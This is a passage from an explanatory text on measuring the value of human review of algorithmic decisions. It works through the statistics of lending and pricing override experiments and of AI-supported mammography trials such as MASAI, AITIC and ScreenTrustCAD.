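In the example, suppose closer examination adds 0.2 points to each of the 8,800 cases left unchanged. Those cases account for 1,760 of the 6,000 points, which leaves 4,240 for the overridden ones, or about 3.5 points each instead of 5. If the examination instead caused delays that took 0.2 points off each unchanged case, the true gain per overridden case would be about 6.5. With 12% of cases overridden, any effect on the unchanged cases distorts the estimate by about seven times the size of that effect,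 and the distortion is worse when overrides are rarer.

Costello and colleagues could not observe how closely lenders monitored their customers. They emailed a selected group of lenders, and seven replied. From these replies, they assumed that staffing, hours and incentives had not changed, so extra attention to some customers meant less for others. They thought it unlikely that the slider had made lenders use their hours better. It could have, though, because the email and the slider both prompted lenders to think about what they knew about particular customers.

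A fixed budget causes a similar problem. If a lender raises one customer's credit line early in the month, less money may be left for a later customer whose recommendation nobody changed.

Blocking overrides at random after people have proposed them avoids much of this difficulty. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which the fashion retailer Zalando did this. An algorithm sets Zalando's prices by default, and managers can override it with larger discounts. The first experiment covered 32,000 products whose proposed overrides scored poorly on a measure of predicted profit margin. Blocking those overrides raised profits. Managers had proposed an override for every product in both arms, so comparing the arms gives the effect of the overrides without any division. The attention managers gave products before proposing overrides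 was also the same in both arms. The car-parts experiment shares this advantage if merchants made their decisions without knowing where the company would ignore them.

Zalando's second experiment covered 650,000 products, including those for which no manager had proposed an override. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Overrides made up only about 7% of daily prices, so an effect averaged over all prices is about a fourteenth of the effect per override and much harder to detect. Huelden and colleagues found that the overrides predicted to do well raised profits, so the lack of a significant average effect on profit partly reflects good and bad overrides cancelling out.

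### The cases people chose to change

Even if the assumption holds, the 5 points in the example are an average over the 1,200 cases that people chose to override. Perhaps 900 of those overrides corrected an error and gained 10 points each, while 300 spoiled a correct output and lost 10 points each. The model may also have made 2,100 errors that nobody noticed, or none. The estimate is 5 points either way, because unnoticed errors change neither the total gain nor the number of overrides. Reviewer error capture, however, would be 30% with the unnoticed errors and 100% without them.

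Some errors never come up for review. The car-parts merchants reviewed only parts the algorithm had marked for removal, so their overrides don't measure how well they would spot parts that sold poorly but that the algorithm had wrongly kept.

People may also override a model for reasons other than correcting an error. If lenders gave contested customers more credit to win orders, they may have agreed with the model about the risk and accepted it anyway. The model predicted late payment, but the lenders also cared about sales. Lenders paid only for prompt repayment might have left those credit lines alone, which would have changed the effect per override even with the same model and customers.

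The 2025 experiment had a record of what the algorithm got wrong, because Kesavan and colleagues could compare forecasts with actual demand. If the algorithm's error on a product is ε and the merchant changes the forecast by η, the new error is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Variation in the merchants' changes would by itself have added 2,361 to the variance. But the changes tended to go in the opposite direction to the algorithm's errors, and this reduced it by 4,130. The net reduction was about 1,770, so the merchants made forecasts more accurate overall. Kesavan and colleagues caution that better forecasts don't necessarily mean higher profits.

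The average gain per override also doesn't predict what another override would achieve. People presumably start with the cases they know most about, so a lender told to move the slider twice as often might soon run out of useful private information. For the car-parts retailer, the results by product stage support letting merchants keep making the decisions about new parts and leaving older parts to the algorithm. George Mason University describes another way the work could be divided, with merchants choosing the products and the algorithm distributing them among stores. Merchants would then be making different decisions, so the 5.77% loss is weak evidence of how well they would do.

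## The Swedish mammography trial that removed one of two readers

The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) varied how many people looked at each case, whereas the lending and retail experiments varied how freely people could depart from a model. Two radiologists read the mammograms of half of about 106,000 women, as usual. For the other half, an AI system scored the images and a single radiologist read most of them. The AI arm needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found more cancers. At least one radiologist looked at every examination in both arms, so the trial has no automated-only arm. For most women, it compares one reader supported by AI to two readers without AI.

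### Double reading and the cancers that get through

Under double reading, which European guidelines recommend, two radiologists read each mammogram and either clear the woman or recall her for further tests. In the region where MASAI took place, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment, and difficult images can go to a consensus meeting where two radiologists decide together.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Each second reading takes a radiologist's time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

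Both readers sometimes miss a cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Some of these tumours grow quickly between screens, but in retrospective studies, 20–30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

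Interval cancers also reduce the problem of selective labels. Women whom the radiologists have cleared don't get biopsies, so nobody knows at the time of screening which cancers the radiologists missed. Two years of follow-up reveals some of them.

### From the X-ray room to the reading list

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 of them opted out of the trial. After the radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive automatically assigned the examination to one of the two arms with equal probability. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which arm it was in. Radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the images.

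In the AI arm, the commercial system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without marks and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

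Lång and colleagues reported interim results after the first 80,033 women. In the AI arm, the cancers fell across the scores as follows.

| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

In the AI arm, 92% of women had a single reader, but 85% of the cancers were found among the 7% who still had two. The software failed to score another 306 examinations, which got ordinary double reading and stayed in the AI arm for the analysis, following the intention-to-treat principle.

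### Fewer readings and more cancers

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the 105,934 randomized women, except 19 who were excluded, for two years. The table also includes raw counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and false positives from Jampel's *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography* (2025).

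| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that the radiologists found at screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they cleared.

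The AI arm detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control arm, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). It found 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives.

It also needed 48,444 fewer readings, a cut of 44.2%. Nobody timed the radiologists, so the hours saved can only be estimated. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim saving of 36,886 readings equalled 4.6 months of work for one radiologist, assuming a rate of 50 examinations an hour. If radiologists take longer over each examination when reading alone, the time saved is smaller.

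### Why "no worse" does not mean "better"

A process that saves this much labour may be worth having even if it prevents no additional interval cancers, as long as it does not lead to many more. Researchers therefore set a noninferiority margin in advance, the largest worsening they will accept as "no worse". MASAI's margin was 20%, so the trial had to show that the interval cancer rate in the AI arm was less than 1.20 times the rate under double reading.

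On the final counts, a 20% increase would have meant about 19 more interval cancers among 53,000 women. That is one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, or for about 52 hours of a radiologist's time at 50 readings an hour. Whether to accept that trade-off is a value judgement, and a different health service could reasonably choose a stricter margin.

The observed ratio was 0.88. For rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of such a ratio depends almost entirely on the two counts:

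√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.1515

Dividing and multiplying 0.88 by *e*<sup>1.96 × 0.1515</sup>, or about 1.346, gives the published 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so Gommers and colleagues could conclude that AI-supported reading was noninferior.

The interval also contains 1, which means equal rates. Applied to the control arm's rate, it corresponds to about 61 to 110 interval cancers in the AI arm, compared with 93 under double reading. If the two processes were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. In the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the word "superior" applies only to a statistically and clinically significant reduction, so it doesn't apply to this result.

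Many people have nevertheless treated the 12% drop as established. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of significant decreases in interval cancer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the drop a clinically relevant improvement. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, correctly described the result as noninferiority rather than superiority.

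The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, including 43 of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the control arm. Gommers and colleagues reported these counts only as description. The difference in aggressive subtypes was the largest in relative terms, but its 95% interval still ran from roughly 51% fewer to 8% more in the AI arm.

The trial passed its test narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI arm instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been 1.21 and the trial would have failed. Equal rates in the two arms would have put the upper end at about 1.33. If the two processes were truly equal, a trial with this many interval cancers would pass only about one time in four. That doesn't invalidate the pass, but even a small bias that made the two arms look alike could have changed the result.

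### More cancers found than avoided

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm than in the control arm, but the AI arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of tumours in each arm, so unless chance explains the difference, about 65 women in the control arm had cancers that neither screening nor two years of follow-up revealed.

The AI arm may have found some of the extra cancers one screening round earlier, which may benefit some women. Others might never have caused any harm. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Healthcare Dive reported that Nereo Segnan, an Italian screening specialist, raised this possibility when commenting on the interim results. Of the 41 extra cancers in those results, 22 were in situ, meaning still confined to the place where they started. Lång and colleagues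 shared the concern, because low-grade in situ tumours may never progress.

The figures for the whole trial look more reassuring. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the additional cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint. The trial also covered only one round of screening, and a more sensitive method tends to find a backlog of tumours in its first round. The American radiologists Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis told Hall that the benefits might not last into later rounds.

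The improvement in sensitivity has the same ambiguity. If the AI arm had found its 338 cancers but had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control arm, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain over the control arm's 73.8% would therefore have appeared even if AI support had not prevented any interval cancers.

### What the second reader had been adding

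The AI arm differed from the control arm in several ways at once. Most images lost a reader, while radiologists gained risk scores, marks on suspicious spots and an instruction to recall the top 1%. The trial measured the effect of the whole package:

extra cancers found = cancers gained through AI support − cancers lost with the second reader

In the interim results, screening with AI support detected 41 more cancers than standard screening. To estimate how many cancers AI support added, we have to add those that the missing second readers would have found. If they would have found 5, AI support added 46, and if they would have found 16, it added 57. The figure of 16 comes from applying the meta-analysis to the 36,815 women who had one reader. It is probably too high, because most of the cancers were among women who still had two readers.

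The team never ran the AI on the control arm's images, so nobody knows which of the 203 cancers in that arm would have had low scores, and the removed reader's contribution at each score can't be calculated. Scoring those images without showing anyone the result would have let researchers compare the arms score by score. Among examinations with scores of 1 to 7, for instance, radiologists in the AI arm saw no marks, so any difference between the arms would have come from the missing reader and from knowing that the score was low.

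This gap may be repairable, because Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms for reanalysis with updated software. Running the original version on the control images would supply the missing scores. To isolate the second reader's contribution, researchers would also need a record of each control-arm radiologist's decision. Even that record would be imperfect, because the second radiologist had seen the first one's assessment.

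MASAI also cannot show what would happen if no radiologist read the low-risk images, an idea that Lång and colleagues list among other people's proposals. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, and automatic clearance would have missed all six at that screen. These six are only the numerator of reviewer error capture. The denominator also includes the cancers that those radiologists missed, and in earlier studies of the same software more than half of interval cancers had scores below 10. Jessie Gommers, quoted by ecancer, said the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI.

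The interim data show that radiologists did overrule the software on the examinations it rated riskiest. It flagged 490 examinations as the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women by default. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301. Had they recalled all 490, at least 28% would have had cancer, about the same share as among all the women recalled in that arm, but false alarms in the arm could have risen by about half. The number of interval cancers among the 301 women would show how much harm the overrides did.

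### The same sixteen radiologists

Sixteen radiologists read the images for both arms. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die and read the control list if it landed on 1 to 3 or the AI list if it landed on 4 to 6, so she always knew which arm she was reading.

Sharing the radiologists helped balance skill between the arms. They ranged from one who read about 700 cases a year to twelve who read at least 5,000, so two separate teams of eight could easily have differed in skill. The die spread strong and weak readers over both arms, but it can't have fully determined how they divided their time. The control arm accounted for 64% of all readings, so radiologists must have given it longer or more sessions than an even die would have produced.

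The disadvantage is contamination. A radiologist who has spent months looking at AI marks may learn to notice faint calcifications that she used to overlook, and she would then notice them in the control arm too. This would improve double reading and narrow the gap between the arms, so MASAI would understate how many more cancers radiologists find with AI support.

A radiologist who uses the AI's marks may come to rely on them and read less well without them. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared results before and after adoption over a few months, so other changes could explain the fall. If something similar happened in Malmö, the control arm did worse than ordinary double reading would, and the trial makes the AI look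 better than it should.

A radiologist who knows the arm may also look harder when she knows that nobody will check her reading. She would know this in everyday practice too, so her extra care is part of the pathway effect, but any effort she makes only because she is in a trial is not.

 

The trial protocol *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* warns that unblinded clinicians may feel pressure to outdo the AI or may rely on it too much, so the trial gives some radiologists a sham AI to hide which arm they are in. In MASAI, radiologists would bias the results toward the AI if they put extra effort into the AI list, and against it if they tried to beat the AI on the control list.

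Lång and colleagues wanted the AI to influence the radiologists. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers. They cited the unchanged rate of false positives as evidence that this did no harm. That rate addresses the worry about needless recalls, but not the risk that radiologists miss cancers because they trust low scores too much. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, an AI missed certain cancers. Ten British readers found a median of 71% of those cancers on their own, but 39% when they worked with the AI.

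The final interval cancer result is a better defence because it measures missed cancers directly. But it is an average over all scores, so an improvement at high scores could mask an excess at low ones. Lång and colleagues also warned that over-reliance could grow over time.

They also addressed a difference in experience. Only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone, which slightly favours the AI arm, but just one of the sixteen did not meet this requirement. In their discussion, they name the single centre as the main limitation and do not mention the effect of sharing radiologists between arms. Outside commentators also focused on other limitations. Amy Patel, another radiologist Hall interviewed, noted that American mammograms usually have one reader, and Miranda Gómez mentioned the use of a single AI system and type of machine. In *Ten Years of Artificial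 Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) rated the certainty of MASAI's evidence as moderate, marking it down only because it came from one programme, one system and one reading protocol. They recommend that future trials randomize whole screening units, which would also make it easier to keep the radiologists in each arm separate.

Figures from before the trial give a rough check on contamination. The programme had been recalling 2.1% of women and finding about 5 cancers per 1,000. In the interim results, the control arm had a recall rate of 2.0% and 5.1 cancers per 1,000. Double reading therefore doesn't seem to have become much better or worse, although a 10% change could easily go unnoticed in numbers of this size. Worse reading in the control arm could explain the whole rise in detection only if the programme had been finding about 6.4 cancers per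 1,000 before the trial.

The noninferiority result is more fragile. If shared learning hid a quarter of the true difference between the arms on the logarithmic scale, the corrected ratio would be 0.84, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.25. The best estimate would favour the AI more strongly, but the upper end of the interval would exceed the 1.20 limit.

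## Breast screening studies that read every mammogram both ways

MASAI could not show which cancers the missing second reader would have found, because each woman's mammogram went through only one of the two processes. In a paired design, radiologists read each mammogram both in the usual way and under the new process, and researchers compare the two decisions for each woman.

### Counting the disagreements

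The English trial CADET II tested computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Its main group had 28,723 women, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). Each mammogram got the standard double reading and also a reading by one person using the software. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that, of the 227 cancers found by at least one process, double reading found 199 and the single reader with software found 198. These totals fill three cells of a two-by-two table: 170 cancers found by both processes, 29 found only by double reading, and 28 found only by the single reader with software.

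| | Double reading found it | Double reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Single reader with software found it | 170 | 28 |
| Single reader with software missed it | 29 | unknown |

The 170 cancers that both processes found don't help to show which process is better, and neither do the cancers that both missed. Only the 57 disagreements do. If the two processes are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and about half should fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from even. With *b* and *c* for the two kinds of disagreement, the statistic is

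(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (29 − 28)² / 57 ≈ 0.018

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 89% of the time, which matches the published P value of 0.89. The result would have reached the usual 5% threshold if the 57 disagreements had split about 36 to 21.

A nearly even split doesn't prove the processes are equal. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √57, or about 15 cancers, so the true difference might be anywhere from 16 fewer cancers found by the single reader with software than by double reading to 14 more.

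Separate arms would have left much more uncertainty. If each process had its own arm of 28,723 women and the counts were again 199 and 198, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(199 + 198), or about 39 cancers, because the number of women with cancer in each arm would also vary by chance. To match the precision of the paired design, each arm would need about seven times as many women (397 ÷ 57), or about 400,000 in total.

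If both processes find *a* cancers, only the first finds another *b*, and only the second finds another *c*, the variance of the difference in cancers found is roughly *b* + *c* with pairing and 2*a* + *b* + *c* without it. Pairing therefore reduces the variance most when the two processes usually agree, but it requires more readings of each mammogram. CADET II needed three instead of one or two.

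Pairing also made small differences in recall easier to detect. Double reading led to the recall of 3.4% of women, while a single reader with software recalled 3.9%, a difference far too large to be due to chance in a group of this size.

CADET II also randomized women to double reading only, to a single reader with software only, or to both, in the ratio 1:1:28. The two small groups had fewer than 1,200 women each and yielded 12 and 8 cancers, too few for a useful test of whether people read differently when a mammogram gets only one kind of reading.

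*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a trial of cervical screening in Manchester, randomly assigned a third of the slides to manual reading only and two-thirds to both manual and automation-assisted reading. In assisted reading, a machine picked out the parts of the slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and a person looked at those. Assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for precancerous changes that were moderate or worse, and Kitchener and colleagues did not recommend it.

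One of the machines also marked some slides as needing no further review, which amounts to an automated-only pathway. People had also read those slides manually, so the team could count what the machine would have missed. In routine samples, this was less than 1% of the precancerous changes.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

In the Spanish trial AITIC, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her team in Córdoba applied two strategies to the mammograms of 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, so that each examination went through both. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination independently, without AI. Under the AI strategy, Transpara, the system used in MASAI, first scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal, and no radiologist evaluated them, according to the registered plan reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Artificial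 Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the main results.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
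| Women recalled who had no cancer | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy cut radiologists' readings by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers. It also recalled about 190 more women without cancer. The recall rate rose by 14.8% in relative terms, so the strategy failed the noninferiority test for recall, which had a margin of 5%.

The programme's rules may have contributed to the rise. Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader wants to, without a consensus meeting or arbitration (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*). An AI mark that makes one radiologist suspicious can therefore lead to a recall that nobody else checks.

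The standard strategy alone found 24 cancers and the AI strategy alone found 54. McNemar's statistic is 30² ÷ 78, or about 11.5, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. If the same totals of 198 and 228 had come from separate arms of 31,301 women each, a gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, and the trial would have been inconclusive.

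Of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found, 11 were in examinations that the AI had labelled low-risk. Subtracting these 11 from the totals separates the effect of leaving images unread from the effect of reading the others with AI support. This calculation was not possible in MASAI, because its readings were not paired.

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found, standard strategy | Cancers found, AI strategy |
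|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| 8–10 | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |

Leaving the low-risk examinations unread meant missing 11 cancers, while AI support on the remaining examinations helped detect 41 more. A programme could in principle detect all of these cancers by using AI support and still having people read every examination. This would require about 39,800 more readings, or roughly 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers.

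The other 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed had scores of 8 to 10. Two radiologists read those examinations with AI support and did not recall the women, although at least one radiologist working without AI did. Automatic clearance therefore did not cause these misses.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a statement by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with AI to 54 missed without it. The 54 include every cancer that only the AI strategy found, so the comparable figure is 24. The company also reports that 91% of the cancers missed with AI, presumably 10 of the 11, had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers. These cancers were probably hard to see, and a single human reader might have missed many of them too.

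Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build a three-dimensional picture of the breast from many X-ray images. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) gives the workload reduction for each type of image, which allows an estimate of how many examinations of each type went unread. The AI cleared about one cancer per 1,000 low-risk tomosynthesis examinations and about one per 5,400 low-risk ordinary mammograms. These rates are based on nine and two cancers, respectively, so the true difference could be much smaller. But the rise in detection also came almost entirely from ordinary mammograms. In tomosynthesis, AI support seems to have found about as many extra cancers as automatic clearance missed.

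Other studies suggest a smaller loss. In the year before AITIC, Córdoba's radiologists read every examination with AI support, and Elías-Cabot and colleagues found that only one of the 108 cancers detected was in an examination the AI rated low-risk. In AITIC, 11 of the 198 cancers found by standard reading were in examinations rated low-risk. Chance may explain part of the gap. It may also have arisen because radiologists in the earlier year could see the AI's findings, unlike the standard readers in AITIC. If a lack of marks reassured them, they would have missed some of the same cancers as the AI, making it look safer than it was. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study with a result in between. The study estimated that AI triage would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening while cutting human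 reading by about 70%.

Even AITIC's 11 cancers are a minimum, because some women whom the AI cleared may have had cancers that both standard readers also missed. If there were 11 of those, the readers caught 50% of the cancers in low-risk examinations, and if there were 33, they caught 25%.

### Three readers in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm compared several combinations of readers on the same mammograms. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit independently read the examinations of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, a consensus panel of two radiologists, who could see the AI's scores and marks, discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

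The researchers could then work out what each combination would have found by counting only the examinations that its members had flagged.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 |
| Women recalled after consensus | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 |

The noninferiority margin was a 15% relative reduction in cancers found, and both combinations with AI were well within it. Dembrower and colleagues also called one radiologist plus AI superior to two radiologists. That claim depends on the 27 cancers on which the AI and the second radiologist disagreed. The AI flagged 19 of them, and the radiologist flagged the other 8. McNemar's test gives a two-sided P value of 0.034, and the exact binomial version gives 0.052. The published value of 0.017 corresponds to a one-sided test. One radiologist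 plus AI was therefore very unlikely to be much worse than two radiologists, but the evidence that it was better is borderline.

There were few disagreements partly because both combinations included the first radiologist's reading, so any cancer she flagged was automatically an agreement. Separate arms would have needed about 19 times as many women per arm for the same precision, so reading every mammogram both ways reduced the required sample much more than it did in CADET II.

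In the column for AI alone, people still reviewed all 3,162 examinations that the AI flagged, and the panel dismissed 2,301 of them, so this was not an automated-only pathway. Nobody would have looked at the examinations that the AI cleared. The pathway would have missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist flagged, but found 19 that neither radiologist did. The study therefore supports replacing the first two readers with AI more than it supports removing people altogether.

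Subtracting the published totals from one another also shows how the panel treated a flag that came from only one source.

| Only reader to flag the examination | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist | 1,030 | 160 | 8 |
| AI | 1,898 | 87 | 19 |

The panel recalled 16% of the women whom only the second radiologist had flagged, but 5% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women recalled, 5% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. The panel seems to have required stronger evidence to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two radiologists had seen nothing made the panel less likely to recall these women, and that the study therefore underestimates the AI. The AI may also have flagged many obvious false positives and a few clear cancers, which would produce the same pattern.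 Follow-up of the women the panel didn't recall would help to settle this.

### When arbitrators overrule the AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, analysed old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, so they knew who had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. In the human workflow, they used the recorded decisions of the two original readers. In the AI workflow, they kept the first reader and replaced the second with Google's AI system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system's threshold needed recalibration when screening sites later ran it live.

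Some cases in each workflow went to arbitration, in which a pair of readers makes the final decision. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every proposed recall. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, 3,449 from the human workflow and 5,283 from the AI workflow. The human workflow already had arbitration decisions, but Warren and colleagues had the readers arbitrate those cases again so that study conditions would be the same for both workflows.

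After arbitration, the two workflows performed about equally. The human workflow identified 48.0% of the cancers and the AI workflow 49.2%, and both cleared nearly 97% of the women without cancer. These sensitivities look low because the cancers include interval cancers and those found at the next screening round, three years later. Each reader pair decided many cases, so its decisions were not independent, and Warren and colleagues used a version of McNemar's test that allows for this.

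Arbitration removed most of the AI workflow's lead in flagging cancers that the original screening had missed, so most of the chance to find them earlier was lost. Of 371 such cancers, at least one reader in the AI workflow had flagged about 124 before arbitration, compared with 51 in the human workflow. After arbitration, 31 remained flagged in the AI workflow and 21 in the human workflow.

In total, the arbitrators overruled 93 recalls that the AI had proposed for women who did have cancer. They also overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls it had proposed for women who did not. This means they caught 74% of the AI's false alarms that reached them, which is a direct measure of how often reviewers catch that type of error. For each cancer case they dismissed, they spared about 25 women unnecessary tests. A missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, so the total number of correct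 overrides isn't enough to judge whether the arbitrators balanced the two risks well.

Some of the arbitrators' 93 overrides may also have been reasonable. For 84 of the women, experts had marked where the cancer was. In 36 of those cases, the AI had marked a different area, so the arbitrators may have been right to reject it. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer along with at least one other area. Arbitrators could also compare the mammogram with earlier images, which the AI did not analyse, and an area that had looked the same for years may have seemed harmless. Earlier images were available for three-quarters of the 93 women, compared with half of the AI workflow's arbitrations overall.

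Replacing the second reader with AI halved the initial human readings for the examinations the AI could handle, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimated that reading time would fall by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

The arbitrators' decisions did not affect anyone's care, and only one of the 22 had used AI before. Most said afterwards that they "somewhat trusted" the AI. Arbitrators who learned which of their overrides had been wrong might become more willing to accept its advice.

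### How one reading affects the other

A paired study measures two decisions about the same woman, but the readers may know that someone else will also read her mammogram. They might relax because a colleague could catch what they miss, or look harder because researchers will compare the results. AITIC had no masking, according to its ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

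MAVARIC partly addressed this problem by not telling the people who read the slides which ones would also get an automated reading, so they couldn't take less care over those slides in particular. They could still have taken less care over all the slides, since two-thirds had a second reading, and concealing the assignment can't reveal or prevent that.

In GEMINI, another British study, the human readers did not see the AI's result until they had made their usual decision, so it could not influence that decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes how senior readers then reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged for recall. The senior readers knew that their colleagues had already decided against recall, much as the Stockholm panel did.

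The outcomes of the two pathways also can't be separated once somebody acts on a decision. Suppose the AI flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared, and a biopsy finds cancer. She gets treatment, so nobody will learn whether the tumour would have appeared as an interval cancer under standard double reading or would never have caused her harm. Each woman in a paired study has only one later history, which both pathways share. MASAI could compare interval cancers because it had separate randomized arms. A benefits agency would have the same problem if a clerk and an algorithm both assessed each claim and the agency paid whenever either approved it. The agency could count their disagreements, but it couldn't compare rent arrears under the two pathways.

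This mixing can also distort the estimate for a single reader. Of the 246 cancers credited to AI alone in Stockholm, at least one radiologist had also flagged 227, and the panel knew this when it decided on recall. If the AI worked alone, the panel would not have that support, but it also would not be discouraged by knowing that two radiologists had seen nothing. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

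Cancers that neither pathway flags are unknown at first. They count as misses for both, so they lower both sensitivities without changing the difference in the number of cancers found. CADET II's figures of 87.7% and 87.2% leave out the interval cancers that both pathways missed. If 100 of those were later diagnosed, both sensitivities would fall to about 61%, and the number of cancers found would still differ by one.

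A paired study calculates how much work a new process would save, but staff do more work than usual during the study. To compare the strategies in AITIC, radiologists made about 85,000 readings instead of the usual 63,000. Under the AI strategy alone, they would read only about a third of the examinations and find cancer in about 20 of every 1,000 they read, instead of 6. With fewer normal images, they might become more alert, or they might recall too many women because they expect to find cancer. They might also spend the saved hours on patients or take longer over each image. To observe these effects, a screening unit has to stop reading the low-risk images for months while other units carry on as before for comparison.

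## Randomizing sites and time periods instead of cases

In November 2026, the British breast screening trial EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in Cambridge, the first of about 30 planned sites. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. One of its main aims is to test whether AI can replace the second person who reads each mammogram. EDITH randomizes whole clinic days, so all the women screened at a centre on the same day go into the same arm, whereas MASAI randomized each woman's examination separately.

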